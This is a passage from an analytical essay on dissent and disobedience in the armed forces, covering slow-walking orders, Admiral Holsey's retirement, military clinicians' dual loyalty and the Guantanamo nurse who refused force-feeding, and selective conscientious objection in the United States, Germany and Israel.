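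The objection to retired generals criticising a president in public is that many people notice their rank and forget that they have retired. A president may also wonder whether the general now briefing him will attack him on television in three years, and may choose his generals for their loyalty instead of their judgement. Retired officers can still be punished. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, after Kelly and other members of Congress reminded troops that they must refuse illegal orders.

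### Slowing the work down

An officer can also accept an order and then do very little to carry it out, which is known as slow-walking. He can commission another study, or keep finding errors in the paperwork until the president loses interest. Defenders of slow-walking can point out that rash orders often lapse, and that a fortnight's delay may prevent a disaster without a public confrontation. To an officer who expects to be replaced if he objects, slow-walking may seem the only way to have any effect.

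Feaver counts this as shirking, and an article on Lawfare condemns "passive resistance through delay or evasion" along with open refusal. The most serious problem is that the superior then decides on false information. In November 2020 James Jeffrey, the American envoy for Syria, told the news site Defense One that his team had always played "shell games" to hide from its own leaders how many American troops were there. President Trump had agreed to leave only a few hundred. Even if there were good reasons to keep more, he could not reconsider the deployment without knowing its size.

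Slow-walking seems the hardest of these steps to defend, because the officer is neither candid before the decision nor loyal after it. He can get some of the same benefit openly by telling his superior that the lawyers need until Friday and that he would like to use that time to change the superior's mind.

### A moral duty to disobey

Andrew Milburn, then a lieutenant colonel in the Marines, went further in *Breaking Ranks* (*Joint Force Quarterly*, 2010). He argued that an officer's oath and code of ethics give him moral autonomy and oblige him to disobey an order he considers immoral. His test was whether the order was likely to harm the nation, the armed forces or the officer's own soldiers without a clearly greater benefit. Members of other professions cannot excuse serious harm by saying that a client insisted on it, and it is hard to see why officers, whose work is deadlier, should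 be held to a lower standard.

The military historian Richard Kohn attacked Milburn's article as a threat to military professionalism. The main problem is its test of whether a policy does more harm than good. Elected leaders are there to make that judgement, and an officer who dislikes a policy will usually think it fails. Maurer calls Milburn's position a half-true cliché, because an order's immorality is not by itself a legal defence for disobeying it.

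Generals may need legal protection less than captains do. Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to disobey a superior commissioned officer, and neither the president nor the defence secretary is one. Maurer concludes that prosecutors could hardly convict a general of disobeying either of them, except by stretching an offence such as dereliction of duty. The president can still dismiss or replace the general at once. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion that arises when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate the constitutional liberties of people in the United States.

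*The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) looks for a middle position. Braver thinks the army's phrase "illegal, unethical or immoral" favours refusal too much, and he would have officers disobey only orders that are "illegal or manifestly unethical". He would also have them report the refusal to their superiors immediately and risk punishment, which rules out slow-walking. This is a clear improvement on Milburn's test, but "manifestly unethical" is still vague. Courts have spent decades working out what is manifestly unlawful, but no similar body of cases exists for orders that are lawful but wrong.

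### Admiral Holsey's retirement

Admiral Alvin Holsey took over Southern Command in November 2024. Such posts typically last three to four years, according to Michigan Public (2025). In October 2025, two days after the fifth strike on an alleged drug boat, he and Hegseth announced that he would retire in December. Hegseth gave no reason. In December Holsey spoke privately to senior members of the congressional armed services committees. Britzky (2025), in *Commander in charge of US military operations in the Caribbean retires*, reports that he handed over to his deputy on 12 December at a ceremony where the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, praised him.

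The reasons for his departure are less certain. Unnamed sources told CNN, Britzky's employer, that Hegseth thought Holsey was not moving aggressively enough against traffickers, while officials at Southern Command worried that the strikes were illegal. The dispute reportedly peaked at a meeting with Hegseth and Caine on 6 October. One source said that Holsey offered to leave and that they set the offer aside. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Hegseth had told him to step down. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon asked admiral in charge of boat strikes operation to retire* then quoted an unnamed Pentagon official as saying that Holsey "was not fired, he was asked to retire on good terms". Holsey told lawmakers that his reasons were personal and unrelated to the military build-up around Venezuela, according to The New York Sun's *Commander of American Forces in Latin America Steps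 Down* (2025).

The Pentagon official's remark is good evidence that the retirement was not entirely Holsey's idea, because the Pentagon had every reason to say that he left freely. It does not show that he left over the legality of the strikes. None of these accounts establishes that Holsey objected to a particular strike, let alone refused to carry one out, and he has not claimed to be protesting. If the anonymous accounts are right, he largely followed the doctrine by arguing in private, offering to step down, saying nothing against the policy in public and talking to Congress. The strikes continued, and the public still doesn't know whether the admiral responsible for the region thought they were legal.

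Lamothe (2026) reports in *Hegseth thwarted internal efforts to extend top Army general's career* that Hegseth has removed dozens of generals and admirals, often without saying why. An unexplained retirement can discourage candour as much as a dismissal, because other officers have to guess which remarks to avoid. In October 2026 retired officers warned in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) that military leaders must be able to give candid advice, raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. These retired officers know the profession from inside, but nobody can measure how much advice officers have withheld.

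### Deliberative friction

Kurt Shulkitas's proposal, published in September 2026, is meant for lawful orders that worry an officer for constitutional reasons. He calls his concern constitutional corrosion, in which officials use their lawful powers to disable another institution or to turn loyalty to the Constitution into loyalty to a person or party. Each step may be legal, and a court might find nothing to rule on. Losing an ordinary contest between Congress and the president does not count as corrosion.

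An officer with a credible concern of this kind would have to put it in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general. The commander would still decide whether and how to carry out the order. Shulkitas calls this deliberative friction, although it adds no delay. He also wants congressional oversight and rules for how commanders handle these concerns and how inspectors general keep them.

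A major in a personnel office might be told to ask candidates for promotion how they would advance the administration's priorities. The question may be harmless, and the major cannot tell whether other offices are asking it. If twelve majors report the same concern, an inspector general can see a pattern that none of them could see alone. American law already protects officers who write to an inspector general or to Congress, but it does not require them to write. A duty to write would make it easier for a cautious major to speak up, because she could say the rules left her no choice. German remonstration also requires officials to object, but only to illegal instructions and only to their own superiors.

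Because the proposal does not require a concern to amount to a legal violation, officers who dislike a president could file a memorandum against every policy he adopts. A signed memorandum is also easy to leak, and a leak would put the kind of public pressure on civilians that loyal dissent is supposed to avoid. Commanders might respond by discussing less in front of their staff.

The memorandum could also harm the person who wrote it. A defence secretary looking for disloyal officers would have a list of dissenters and their reasons. An officer might also use the memorandum as an excuse, filing it and then helping with something she should have refused. The proposal does not change the duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but a procedure that ends with the order going ahead could blur the difference between objecting to an order and refusing it.

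Candour among officers depends heavily on the inspectors general. MS NOW's *The ugly motivation behind the White House's war against inspectors general* (2025) recounts how Hegseth called the Pentagon's inspector general "weaponized" that year and promised to overhaul the complaint channels. But Goldsmith's *Inspectors General Live!* (2026) describes a report on the Iran war that the Pentagon's inspector general, a Trump appointee, issued with two other inspectors general in September. The report contained information that the administration had withheld and that contradicted its public account. Goldsmith thinks that inspectors general have lost strength overall but can still hold the executive to account.

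The scheme would be worth trying with a few additions. The officer should have to state facts and name the institution she thinks the order would damage, which would make blanket objections harder. The commander should have to answer in writing, as Austrian superiors do when an official questions an instruction. The inspector general should keep the names from the defence secretary and tell Congress only how many concerns came in and what they were about.

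## Military doctors and nurses under two duties

Military doctors owe duties both to their patients and to the chain of command, a position known as dual loyalty. When the two conflict, a doctor may in some cases refuse an order that would bind any other soldier, because her profession's rules forbid her to carry it out. A general who thinks a lawful plan is wrong has no such outside authority to cite, and can only argue, comply or leave.

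### Where the exemption comes from

Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons can decide which of the wounded a doctor treats first, and states may not molest or convict anyone for nursing them. Article 16 of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty, limits orders by barring states from compelling medical staff to act against medical ethics. It also bars states from punishing anyone for medical activities that are compatible with those ethics, whoever the patient is. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. Rule 26 of the Red Cross study of customary law contains the same two prohibitions, and *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* describes the rule as applying in every armed conflict. The American government has criticised the study's methods, so an American doctor has a stronger legal basis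 in the 1949 convention.

A nearly identical article covers civil wars. *General protection of medical duties* (1987), the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on that article, explains the terms. Punishment includes administrative measures as well as criminal ones. Compulsion includes ordering a doctor to do nothing, for instance to leave a wounded prisoner untreated. When delegates discussed orders to act, they often gave the example of drugging prisoners to make them talk.

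The medical profession defines its own ethics. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, holds that these are the same in war as in peace. Its rules do not bind states, but the commentary treats them as a point of reference. A private medical body can therefore influence what an army may lawfully order, whereas an association of sergeants cannot.

An American military doctor also needs a licence from a state medical board, which can discipline her for unprofessional conduct even if a commander ordered it. *Ethical Guidelines and Practices for U.S. Military Medical Professionals* (2015), a review by the Defense Health Board, the Pentagon's advisory committee on health, notes that many states let health professionals refuse on moral grounds to perform legal medical procedures, but that this option might not always exist in the military.

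### Five common conflicts

Suppose the mortar sergeant's crew comes in with cuts and sprains, along with an enemy machine-gunner who has a chest wound. The captain tells the battalion doctor to treat the crew first because he needs the mortars firing. This is triage by military value, or reverse triage. Writers whom the Defense Health Board cites would allow it only in an extreme emergency, when returning the lightly wounded to action would make a significant difference to the present battle. The review acknowledges that even this does not fit the Geneva Conventions. The doctor decides the order of treatment, and she can refuse the captain's instruction as unlawful, without relying on professional ethics, because it would breach a treaty that binds the United States. The case is hardest when the position is about to fall and the mortars may be all that protects the wounded, including the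 gunner. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, wants armed forces to state in their doctrine that nobody may press medical staff to set priorities on non-medical grounds.

Commanders who are short of people may also press a doctor to certify that a sailor who has been depressed, or a soldier who was recently near an explosion, is fit for duty. She decides what to certify and can refuse to sign anything she believes is false. Under the Department of Defense's *Medical Program Support for Detainee Operations* (2019), medical staff may not certify a detainee as fit for unlawful treatment or punishment, but may clear him for work, transport or a lawful interrogation. Staff who treat detainees may not advise interrogators, yet clearing a man for questioning is uncomfortably close to advice, because the interrogators learn that his health is no obstacle.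 A doctor who suspects abuse must report it, and can go to an inspector general, criminal investigators or her service's surgeon general as well as her own commander.

Disputes over medical records are quieter. A commander needs to know that a pilot has seizures, but not what a sergeant told a psychiatrist about her marriage. The Defense Health Board found that the rules left clinicians to set their own thresholds for disclosure. For detainees, a senior medical officer approves each disclosure made for a purpose other than treatment, and staff log it. If the medical officer disagrees with the officer who wants the information, he consults his line commander and the lawyers. This can delay the disclosure but may not prevent it. The protocols give him little support because the states that negotiated them let national law override medical confidentiality, a compromise the ICRC called "rather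 unsatisfactory".

Armed forces can also require soldiers to take vaccines and protective drugs. Before the 1991 Gulf war, the Pentagon's only products against some chemical and biological weapons were experimental, and it persuaded the American drug regulator to waive the requirement for soldiers' informed consent. Since 1998 only the president can grant such a waiver. A clinician can judge that an individual soldier has a medical reason not to take a drug. If she objects to the programme itself, she can ask to be excused from giving the drug. Her ethical case for being excused is weaker than in the other conflicts of duty if the drug is an approved vaccine, because it normally benefits the patient too, and civilian medicine also accepts some compulsory measures against infection.

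The two duties conflict most sharply over force-feeding hunger strikers. The World Medical Association tells doctors not to force-feed a prisoner who understands what he is refusing. Under the 2019 instruction, a detention commander may order the treatment if the senior medical officer recommends it. A physician must first find that it is immediately necessary to prevent death or serious harm, warn the prisoner of the risks and try to change his mind. A doctor can therefore object by declining to recommend the feeding, but a nurse told to insert the tube can only refuse. Guantanamo now has a chief medical officer who reports to an assistant secretary in the Pentagon instead of the local commander. If a commander there rejects the officer's decision about a detainee's care, the officer refers the dispute to officials in Washington, who must resolve it within seven days.

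### The nurse who refused

In the summer of 2014 a navy nurse at Guantanamo refused to take part in force-feeding hunger strikers. He was a lieutenant and former submariner with eighteen years of service, and the public has never learned his name. As the Miami Herald's *Navy nurse who refused to force-feed at Guantánamo keeps his job* explains, a doctor assessed each hunger striker's weight, malnutrition and missed meals, and an admiral with no medical training approved each feeding. Staff shackled the prisoner to a restraint chair and passed a tube through his nose into his stomach, up to twice a day. The Pentagon maintained that force-feeding was legal and medically sound, and that American prisons and hospitals used the same procedure.

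The navy sent the nurse home. According to his lawyer, Ronald Meister, the navy first sought to punish him without trial, but he asked for a court-martial instead. Military Times' *Navy will not discharge Guantanamo nurse* (2015) reports that the navy then dropped the criminal charges and began proceedings to discharge him, but abandoned them in April 2015. Lawfare's *Navy Weighing Fate of Nurse who Refused To Perform Guantanamo Force-Feeding Procedures* says that an early discharge could have cost him his pension.

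The nurse kept his job, but Meister told The Huffington Post (2015) that the navy had taken him off nursing, restricted his access to patient information and given him low-level administrative work. Officials also moved to revoke his security clearance. They restored it only in 2016, nearly two years after his refusal and a few months before he was due to retire, according to Military Times' *Nurse who refused to force-feed at Guantanamo back to duty* (2016). The draft charges and his written defence went into his service record, where a promotion board could read them.

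The case never reached a court, so nobody ruled on whether medical ethics justified the refusal. Meister argued that an order to breach professional standards is itself unlawful, and that the armed forces generally cannot order chaplains or lawyers to ignore theirs. In an earlier case, Captain Howard Levy, a U.S. Army dermatologist, refused in 1966 to train Special Forces medics, partly because he thought they used medicine for military ends. A court-martial sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The nurse had a stronger claim because the order was to treat a patient against the patient's will, while Levy had refused to teach and had also urged soldiers not to fight in Vietnam.

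Officials said he was the only one to refuse among the hundreds of doctors, nurses and medics who had taken part over the years. Some of the others presumably thought they were saving lives. Some may have kept their doubts to themselves because they saw what happened to him or expected similar treatment. His refusal did not stop the feedings, since a colleague could take over.

### Psychologists and interrogation

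Rubenstein and colleagues argue in *Advancing Medical Professionalism in US Military Detainee Treatment* that the Pentagon and the CIA required health professionals to take part in abusive interrogation and in force-feeding. Psychologists were the most deeply involved. In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that two psychologists under contract to the CIA had devised the agency's harshest interrogation methods, including waterboarding. Psychologists also advised military interrogators at Guantanamo.

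Their professional code gave those who doubted this work little support. From 2002, if psychologists' ethical duties conflicted with the law or a governing authority, the American Psychological Association's code told them to make their commitment to the code known and try to resolve the conflict. If that failed, they could follow the authority, so the code allowed them to obey under protest. The association changed the rule in 2010 so that it could not excuse violations of human rights. In 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer whom the association had hired to investigate, concluded that some of its officials had worked with Pentagon officials to keep its guidance on interrogations loose. Several of the people he criticised rejected his findings and sued. In August 2015 the association barred its members from taking part in national security interrogations.

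Professional licensing did not deter this work either. In 2010 New York's licensing office declined to investigate an army psychologist who had advised on interrogations at Guantanamo, because it did not consider that work the practice of psychology. Since then the Department of Defense has kept "behavioral science" consultants, who support interrogations, separate from the staff who treat detainees. This protects detainees from being treated by someone who reports to their interrogators. But the consultants have no patients, so they lack the most obvious professional reason to refuse to help with an interrogation.

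### What the Pentagon adopted

The Pentagon asked the Defense Health Board how far clinicians could refuse procedures or operations to which they objected, and the board's review of March 2015 made sixteen recommendations. Adil Shamoo, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the review, was still urging their adoption at the end of the Obama administration, in his Hastings Center essay *U.S. Military Medical Ethics Guidelines in Limbo*. The Department of Defense's *Medical Ethics in the Military Health System* (2017) adopted much of the advice, with some important changes.

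| The review of 2015 | The instruction of 2017 |
|---|---|
| The clinician's first ethical obligation is to the patient | The patient is "a primary responsibility", but the mission or military necessity may require "additional considerations" |
| Commanders should excuse clinicians from procedures that breach their professional code, licensing standards or core beliefs | Clinicians may state dissent and ask to be excused; the forces accommodate conscience unless this could harm readiness, cohesion or discipline |
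| A code of military medical ethics | Ten short principles |
| Ethics advice for all staff, including those on deployment | Trained consultants, whom staff can reach through an online portal |
| Confidentiality like that of chaplains and military lawyers | No such privilege; more training on what clinicians may disclose |

The instruction adopted the review's advice on training and consultation most fully, probably because that advice took no authority away from commanders. A request to be excused is weaker than the excusal the review proposed, and a commander can nearly always argue that granting the request might harm discipline. In May 2025 the Pentagon amended the instruction to comply with an executive order on gender, but described the change as administrative and left the right to state dissent in place.

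The review's recommendations were fairly moderate. If a procedure offends only the clinician's own beliefs, the senior medical officer should look for a replacement. If it breaches a recognised ethical standard, the people concerned should settle the matter before anyone goes ahead, as far as time allows, so the objection can delay the procedure. If they cannot agree, they put both views to the commander, who makes the final decision on operational readiness. A clinician may not use her objection to avoid hardship duty, or stay behind because she disapproves of an operation whose soldiers she is supposed to treat.

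### Doctor first or officer first

Some writers hold that a doctor in uniform is a doctor first. The best argument for this is that the law of war forbids armies to attack each other's medics because medics treat the wounded of both sides. Gillard notes that military medical staff lose this protection if they commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their medical role. A doctor who withholds care from prisoners to help her own side weakens the trust that protects other medics. Soldiers have a similar reason to want a doctor who puts them first. The Defense Health Board heard that some withheld information or saw civilian doctors because they feared what their commanders would learn.

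The philosopher Michael Gross argues the other side in *Bioethics and Armed Conflict* (2006). He holds that military medicine exists partly to keep an army able to fight, and that a community's claims can outweigh some of a patient's rights when the community's survival is at stake. Much of this is ordinary, since civilian doctors also have duties to the public, such as reporting infectious diseases and telling licensing authorities about unfit drivers. An army also needs surgeons who will help prepare soldiers for battle.

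Gross's argument is persuasive for soldiers but weak for prisoners. Soldiers have joined an institution that may vaccinate them and send them back into danger, and they benefit when their comrades are healthy. Detainees have accepted none of this. The army's aims can properly determine which vaccine soldiers receive or who deploys, but not whether a concussed soldier is fit for duty. A doctor who certifies him as fit anyway misleads the commander and harms the patient. The Pentagon's principles call the medical and military roles "mutually reinforcing", which is usually true but doesn't help a nurse who is ordered to force-feed a detainee.

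### Why the exemption works for clinicians

The nurse could refuse without persuading the navy that force-feeding was wrong, because he could point to a written standard that predated the order and that his superiors could read. Ordinary soldiers who object for reasons of conscience usually have to rely on their own convictions, which a commander cannot check in advance. A written code also limits the objector, because it gives a doctor no right to refuse treatment to an enemy she despises. The psychologists' code shows that a written standard supports refusal only if it forbids an act even when an authority insists on it.

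A licensing body outside the chain of command can punish a doctor for obeying an order. If she signs a false certificate to please her commander, she may lose her livelihood, so she can tell him that she is not free to agree. But the New York decision suggests that this threat is weak unless the licensing body treats work done under military orders as part of the profession and is willing to investigate it.

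The army also has to recognise the role beforehand. It assigns clinicians to medical duties, often marks them with a protected emblem and knows which tasks their profession forbids, so it can plan around a refusal. Few people can claim the exemption and another clinician can usually take over, so refusals disrupt the army little. But because the task can still be done, the exemption protects the nurse's integrity much better than it protects the prisoner.

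## Refusing a particular war or operation

Unlike the nurse at Guantanamo, a soldier who objects to a whole war usually has no professional code to cite, and disobeying the order to go is an offence. Many states nevertheless recognise some soldiers who refuse as conscientious objectors, meaning people whose conscience forbids them to fight, and discharge them or give them unarmed work. Commanders can also avoid the conflict by quietly giving the task to someone else.

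A general objector rejects all wars, while a selective objector rejects a particular war or operation and would fight in others. Suppose the mortar sergeant would defend her own country but believes that the war her brigade is about to join is plain aggression. She is a selective objector, and few states legally recognize selective objection. General objectors have more legal protection. In *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Armenia had violated a man's freedom of conscience by imprisoning him for refusing military service. Australia is unusual in that its Defence Act would exempt from conscription anyone whose conscience does not allow them to take part in a particular war. Parliament added that exemption in 1992, and Australia has conscripted nobody since.

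### How an American soldier becomes an objector

*DoD Instruction 1300.06 Conscientious Objectors* (2017) sets the current American rules. To qualify as a conscientious objector, a soldier must show by clear and convincing evidence that she opposes "war in any form" and that her belief is sincere and deeply held. The belief can be moral or ethical instead of religious, but it cannot rest only on policy, expediency or political views. Someone who wants to choose which wars to fight in is "not a conscientious objector under the law".

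A chaplain interviews each applicant for conscientious objector status and reports on her sincerity, so the conversation is not confidential. A mental health professional also examines her, and an officer from outside her chain of command holds a hearing and recommends a decision. The army discharges approved applicants who oppose all military service, and may instead give unarmed duties to those who oppose only combat. The U.S. Navy gives officers who leave as objectors an honourable discharge, and normally does the same for enlisted sailors.

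The application does not suspend her orders. While she waits, her commanders should, as far as they can, give her the duties that conflict least with her beliefs, but she must still obey a transfer or deployment order and can face a court-martial if she refuses. She can also lose most of her veterans' benefits if she refuses to perform her duties or wear the uniform.

A conscientious objection hearing judges the applicant, not whether an order was lawful or a war was just. A state can therefore recognise a pacifist without conceding anything about the war it is fighting. Recognising a selective objector, who refuses a particular war or operation, is more awkward for the state because it looks like admitting that she may be right.

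### Why American law excludes particular wars

The American rule goes back to *Gillette v. United States* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided two men's cases together. Guy Gillette had refused to report for the Vietnam draft. He was willing to fight in a war of national defence or a United Nations peacekeeping operation, but considered Vietnam unjust. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic already in the army, believed that his church required him to tell just wars from unjust ones, and he concluded that Vietnam was unjust after finishing his infantry training. Nobody doubted either man's sincerity, but the Court ruled against both, with one justice dissenting.

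Haile (2019) explains that the decision depended on the meaning of section 6(j) of the draft law, which exempted people conscientiously opposed to "participation in war in any form". In 1953 a federal appeals court had suggested that "in any form" described participation and not war, reasoning that there is only one kind of war but many ways to take part in it. A selective objector might have qualified under that reading, but the justices thought the words could only mean opposition to all war.

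The justices then had to explain why this did not discriminate against religions that, like Negre's, distinguish between wars. Their main reason was fairness. People object to a particular war on countless grounds, many of them political, and events can quickly remove the objection. Draft boards would have had to decide which grounds were good enough, and the justices feared that articulate, well-educated or well-advised men would win exemptions that others with the same complaint did not. They were more cautious about the government's broader suggestion that individual exemptions threaten democratic decisions, which, if taken seriously, would rule out exemptions for pacifists too.

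The fairness argument is a good one for a draft, in which one man's exemption sends another to war. It is weaker when it rests on the difficulty of judging sincerity. Officers who hear applications already judge whether a pacifist means what he says, and it isn't obvious why a Catholic with a settled view of just war should be harder to judge. The United States ended the draft in 1973, so the rule now mostly affects volunteers. The best justification for applying it to them is that they agreed to fight in wars that other people would choose. That is a real commitment, but a recruit who makes it at eighteen may reasonably assume that the wars will be legal.

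### Major Pfaff's software

Germany has gone furthest towards protecting a selective objector who is already a soldier. *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden*, a campaign pamphlet (Narr, 2006), reports that Major Florian Pfaff twice refused orders to continue working on a military software project in April 2003, a few weeks after the invasion of Iraq. He feared that the software would support the war. Germany was not fighting in Iraq, but Pfaff pointed out that it guarded American bases, let American military aircraft fly over its territory and took part in NATO reconnaissance flights over Turkey, according to DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance*.

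Before he refused, Pfaff raised his doubts with a military chaplain, an army doctor, the parliamentary commissioner and his disciplinary superior, according to Hebeler's *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*. The superior could not rule out that the software would help the war effort and declined to discuss whether the war was legal, but he upheld the order.

A military court demoted Pfaff to captain in February 2004. He appealed, and so did the military prosecutor, who wanted him dismissed. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him. Schultz, in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, explains that the judges relied on Article 4(1) of the constitution, which makes freedom of conscience inviolable. A soldier's decision of conscience must be serious, deep and absolutely binding on him, and facts must support this, but a court may not ask whether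 the decision is correct. The order therefore did not bind Pfaff, and he got his rank back. He had never applied for recognition as a conscientious objector, but JURIST's *German court accepts soldier’s anti-Iraq war defense to not following orders* (2005) notes that he still had the right to object.

The judges also wrote almost thirty pages on the legality of the Iraq war and of Germany's support for it, about which they had grave concerns. Hebeler agrees with the acquittal but considers these pages a mistake. If the test is whether Pfaff was in real moral distress, it matters only that he sincerely thought the war illegal and that his doubts were not absurd. This criticism is right, and it means the case did little for the wider argument about the war. Pfaff won because of his troubled conscience, much as an American pacifist does, and not because he was right about international law.

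Hebeler also writes that when a soldier succeeds in refusing, the state respects freedom of conscience by offering an alternative that spares the soldier's conscience. For a staff officer, that might mean another desk job. This was easy to arrange in Pfaff's case but would be harder for a tank crew on the eve of an attack.

### How German courts and officials have narrowed the ruling

The defence ministry soon issued guidance for its legal advisers and law instructors. *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), by the German civil-rights group Humanistische Union, quotes the guidance's aim of limiting harm to operational readiness as far as possible while giving conscience the respect the constitution requires. The group thought the ministry was trying to evade the judgment.

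The most important limit came from the panel that had acquitted Pfaff, in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung* (2025). A naval petty officer had twice refused orders to get vaccinated against COVID-19 in December 2021 and later called this a decision of conscience. The judges confirmed that conscience can sometimes outweigh an order and make it non-binding, but held that a decision of conscience must be about good and evil. A firm opinion about sound policy, social justice or usefulness does not qualify, nor does worry about one's own health. The judges upheld his dismissal from the service.

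They also kept the rule, from the 2. Wehrdienstsenat's bus-driver ruling, that an unlawful order can still be binding. An officer in Pfaff's position today should therefore not rest his case on the United Nations Charter. He has to show that helping an illegal war would be a moral wrong that he cannot bring himself to commit, though many objectors find it hard to separate the legal objection from the moral one.

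The petty officer's conduct also hurt his case. He had not complained about the orders, asked for their suspension or taken legal advice, and he told the judges that in the end a soldier must decide such things for himself. Pfaff, by contrast, had spent weeks asking for help. These milder forms of dissent did not get his order withdrawn, but they left evidence that his conscience really troubled him.

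General objection is becoming more common in Germany. Applications for recognition as an objector rose from about 200 in 2021 to more than 2,000 in 2024 and more than 3,000 in 2025. Since January 2026 a new law has required young men to fill in a questionnaire about military service, though service remains voluntary. In March 2026 the Bavarian court VG Augsburg held in *Die Musterung ist als Verfahrensvoraussetzung für die Anerkennung als Kriegsdienstverweigerer* that the authorities may require a medical examination for military service before they recognise an objector. In peacetime the state can also weigh an application, especially from a serving soldier, against the Bundeswehr's need to plan its personnel, according to Humanistische Union's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung kein Grundrecht wie jedes andere auch*.

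The right is also weaker for people who flee another country's war. In January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice allowed the extradition of a Ukrainian who said his conscience forbade him to fight. One of its reasons was that Ukraine was defending itself against an unlawful attack. According to an article republished by the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz, an association for victims of Nazi military justice, the same court had earlier halted extraditions when an objector argued that the other state would ignore or punish his refusal.

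### Israeli reservists and the occupied territories

David Zonshein, a reserve officer in the Israeli paratroops, helped found a movement of combat reservists who would defend Israel but would not serve in the West Bank and Gaza. He and seven others each spent about a month in military prison, and asked the Supreme Court to order the army to treat them as it treated pacifists. The conscription law lets the defence minister exempt people for "other reasons", and in practice the minister exempted pacifists on that ground.

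The judges dismissed the petition on 30 December 2002. Aharon Barak, the court's president, was prepared to assume that a selective objector's conscience could be as sincere and as badly torn as a pacifist's, but he thought exempting selective objectors would do the state much more harm. There would be far more of them, and reservists who did serve would feel that the army was risking their lives to spare other people's scruples. Officials would also struggle to tell conscience from opposition to the government's policy. Barak's most persuasive point was that soldiers on the right would claim the exemption too. If some soldiers could refuse to guard settlements, others would soon refuse to remove them. Some did refuse in 2005, when the army evacuated the settlements in Gaza.

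That argument is stronger than the one in *Gillette* because it does not depend on doubting anyone's sincerity. Its weakness is that it assumes denying objector status prevents refusals. Israelis use the term "grey refusal" for cases in which a reservist finds a medical or family reason not to serve, or his commander sends him somewhere else. The army keeps its formal rule, but a soldier with an understanding commander can follow his conscience more easily than one without. The American justices feared this kind of unfairness, and in grey refusal the soldier does not get a hearing.

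The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 has produced new refusals. Tal Mitnick, an 18-year-old, refused conscription that December in protest at the war and spent 185 days in military prison over several consecutive sentences. In October 2024 about 130 soldiers and reservists signed a letter saying that they would stop serving unless the government sought a ceasefire and a deal to free the hostages, and by early 2025 about 200 had signed. In April 2025 nearly 1,000 serving and retired air force reservists published a letter calling for the hostages' return even if that meant ending the war. They did not threaten to refuse, but the army announced that it would dismiss the serving reservists among them. These numbers are small beside the several hundred thousand reservists whom Israel called up, but they do not include grey refusal.

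### Lieutenant Watada

Ehren Watada, an American first lieutenant who refused to go to Iraq, did not qualify as a conscientious objector because he was not a pacifist. He had volunteered after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to an article on ZNetwork by a writer who helped with his defence, he began reading about the war so that he could motivate his soldiers, and concluded that the government had deceived the country into it. He tried to resign his commission, and announced in June 2006 that he would not deploy because taking part would make him a party to war crimes.

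Reassignment might have settled Watada's case. He offered to serve in Afghanistan, but the army did not want soldiers choosing between wars. It offered him a desk job in Iraq, which he turned down because it would still have supported the war. Both positions were consistent, but they left a court-martial as the only option.

Watada's court-martial began in February 2007. The military judge refused to let him challenge the legality of the war, then declared a mistrial in a dispute over whether a statement of facts that Watada had signed amounted to a confession. Benjamin Settle, a civilian federal judge, blocked the army's attempt at a second trial under the constitutional rule against trying someone twice for the same offence. The Justice Department eventually dropped the army's appeal, and Watada left the army in 2009. No court ever ruled on his argument about the war. He went free because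 of the military judge's procedural mistake, so another officer who refuses a war for the same reasons can't count on the same outcome.

### Whether soldiers answer for the war itself

*Gillette* and Barak's judgment both leave it to the government to decide whether a war is just. The philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known defence of a similar division in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He holds political leaders responsible for the decision to go to war and soldiers responsible for how they fight it. Soldiers mostly fight because the state compels them or because they believe they owe it their service, so the war is not their crime. Once they are armed and trying to kill each other, they endanger each other and give up the ordinary right not to be attacked. Walzer concludes that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. On this view, if the sergeant's brigade invades a peaceful neighbour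 and she follows the rules and fires only at its troops, she does them no wrong. Walzer does not conclude that she must go, and he thinks refusal can be admirable. He had written sympathetically about selective objectors during the Vietnam war.

In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan rejects the step about danger. A guard who draws his gun on a bank robber endangers him, but the robber doesn't gain a right to shoot the guard. McMahan argues that people lose their protection by being responsible for an *unjust* threat. The neighbour's soldiers are resisting an invasion, so they keep theirs, and the sergeant wrongs each one she kills. He also denies that war has moral rules of its own that could change this. Compulsion and honest error may excuse her, but they don't make the killing permissible, and she ought to refuse if she has good reason to think the war unjust. McMahan would still keep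 the legal equality of soldiers, because every army believes in its own cause and would otherwise treat its prisoners as murderers.

One objection is that a sergeant can't know whether a war is just, because governments keep the evidence secret and sometimes lie about it. McMahan answers that at most one side in a war is normally in the right, so soldiers who trust their governments will be wrong at least as often as right, and they risk other people's lives. The reply is fair, although it is a better reason for careful doubt than for any particular conclusion about the war she is ordered to fight.

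Seth Lazar has raised a more technical difficulty. If slight responsibility for an unjust war is enough to make someone a legitimate target, then many civilians who voted for it or helped fund it qualify too. If it takes a lot of responsibility, many frightened conscripts don't qualify, and the defenders are hardly permitted to shoot back. This is a serious problem for McMahan's account of whom one may kill, but a much smaller one for his claim that the sergeant should refuse, since she can avoid killing the neighbour's soldiers without knowing exactly how responsible her own comrades are.

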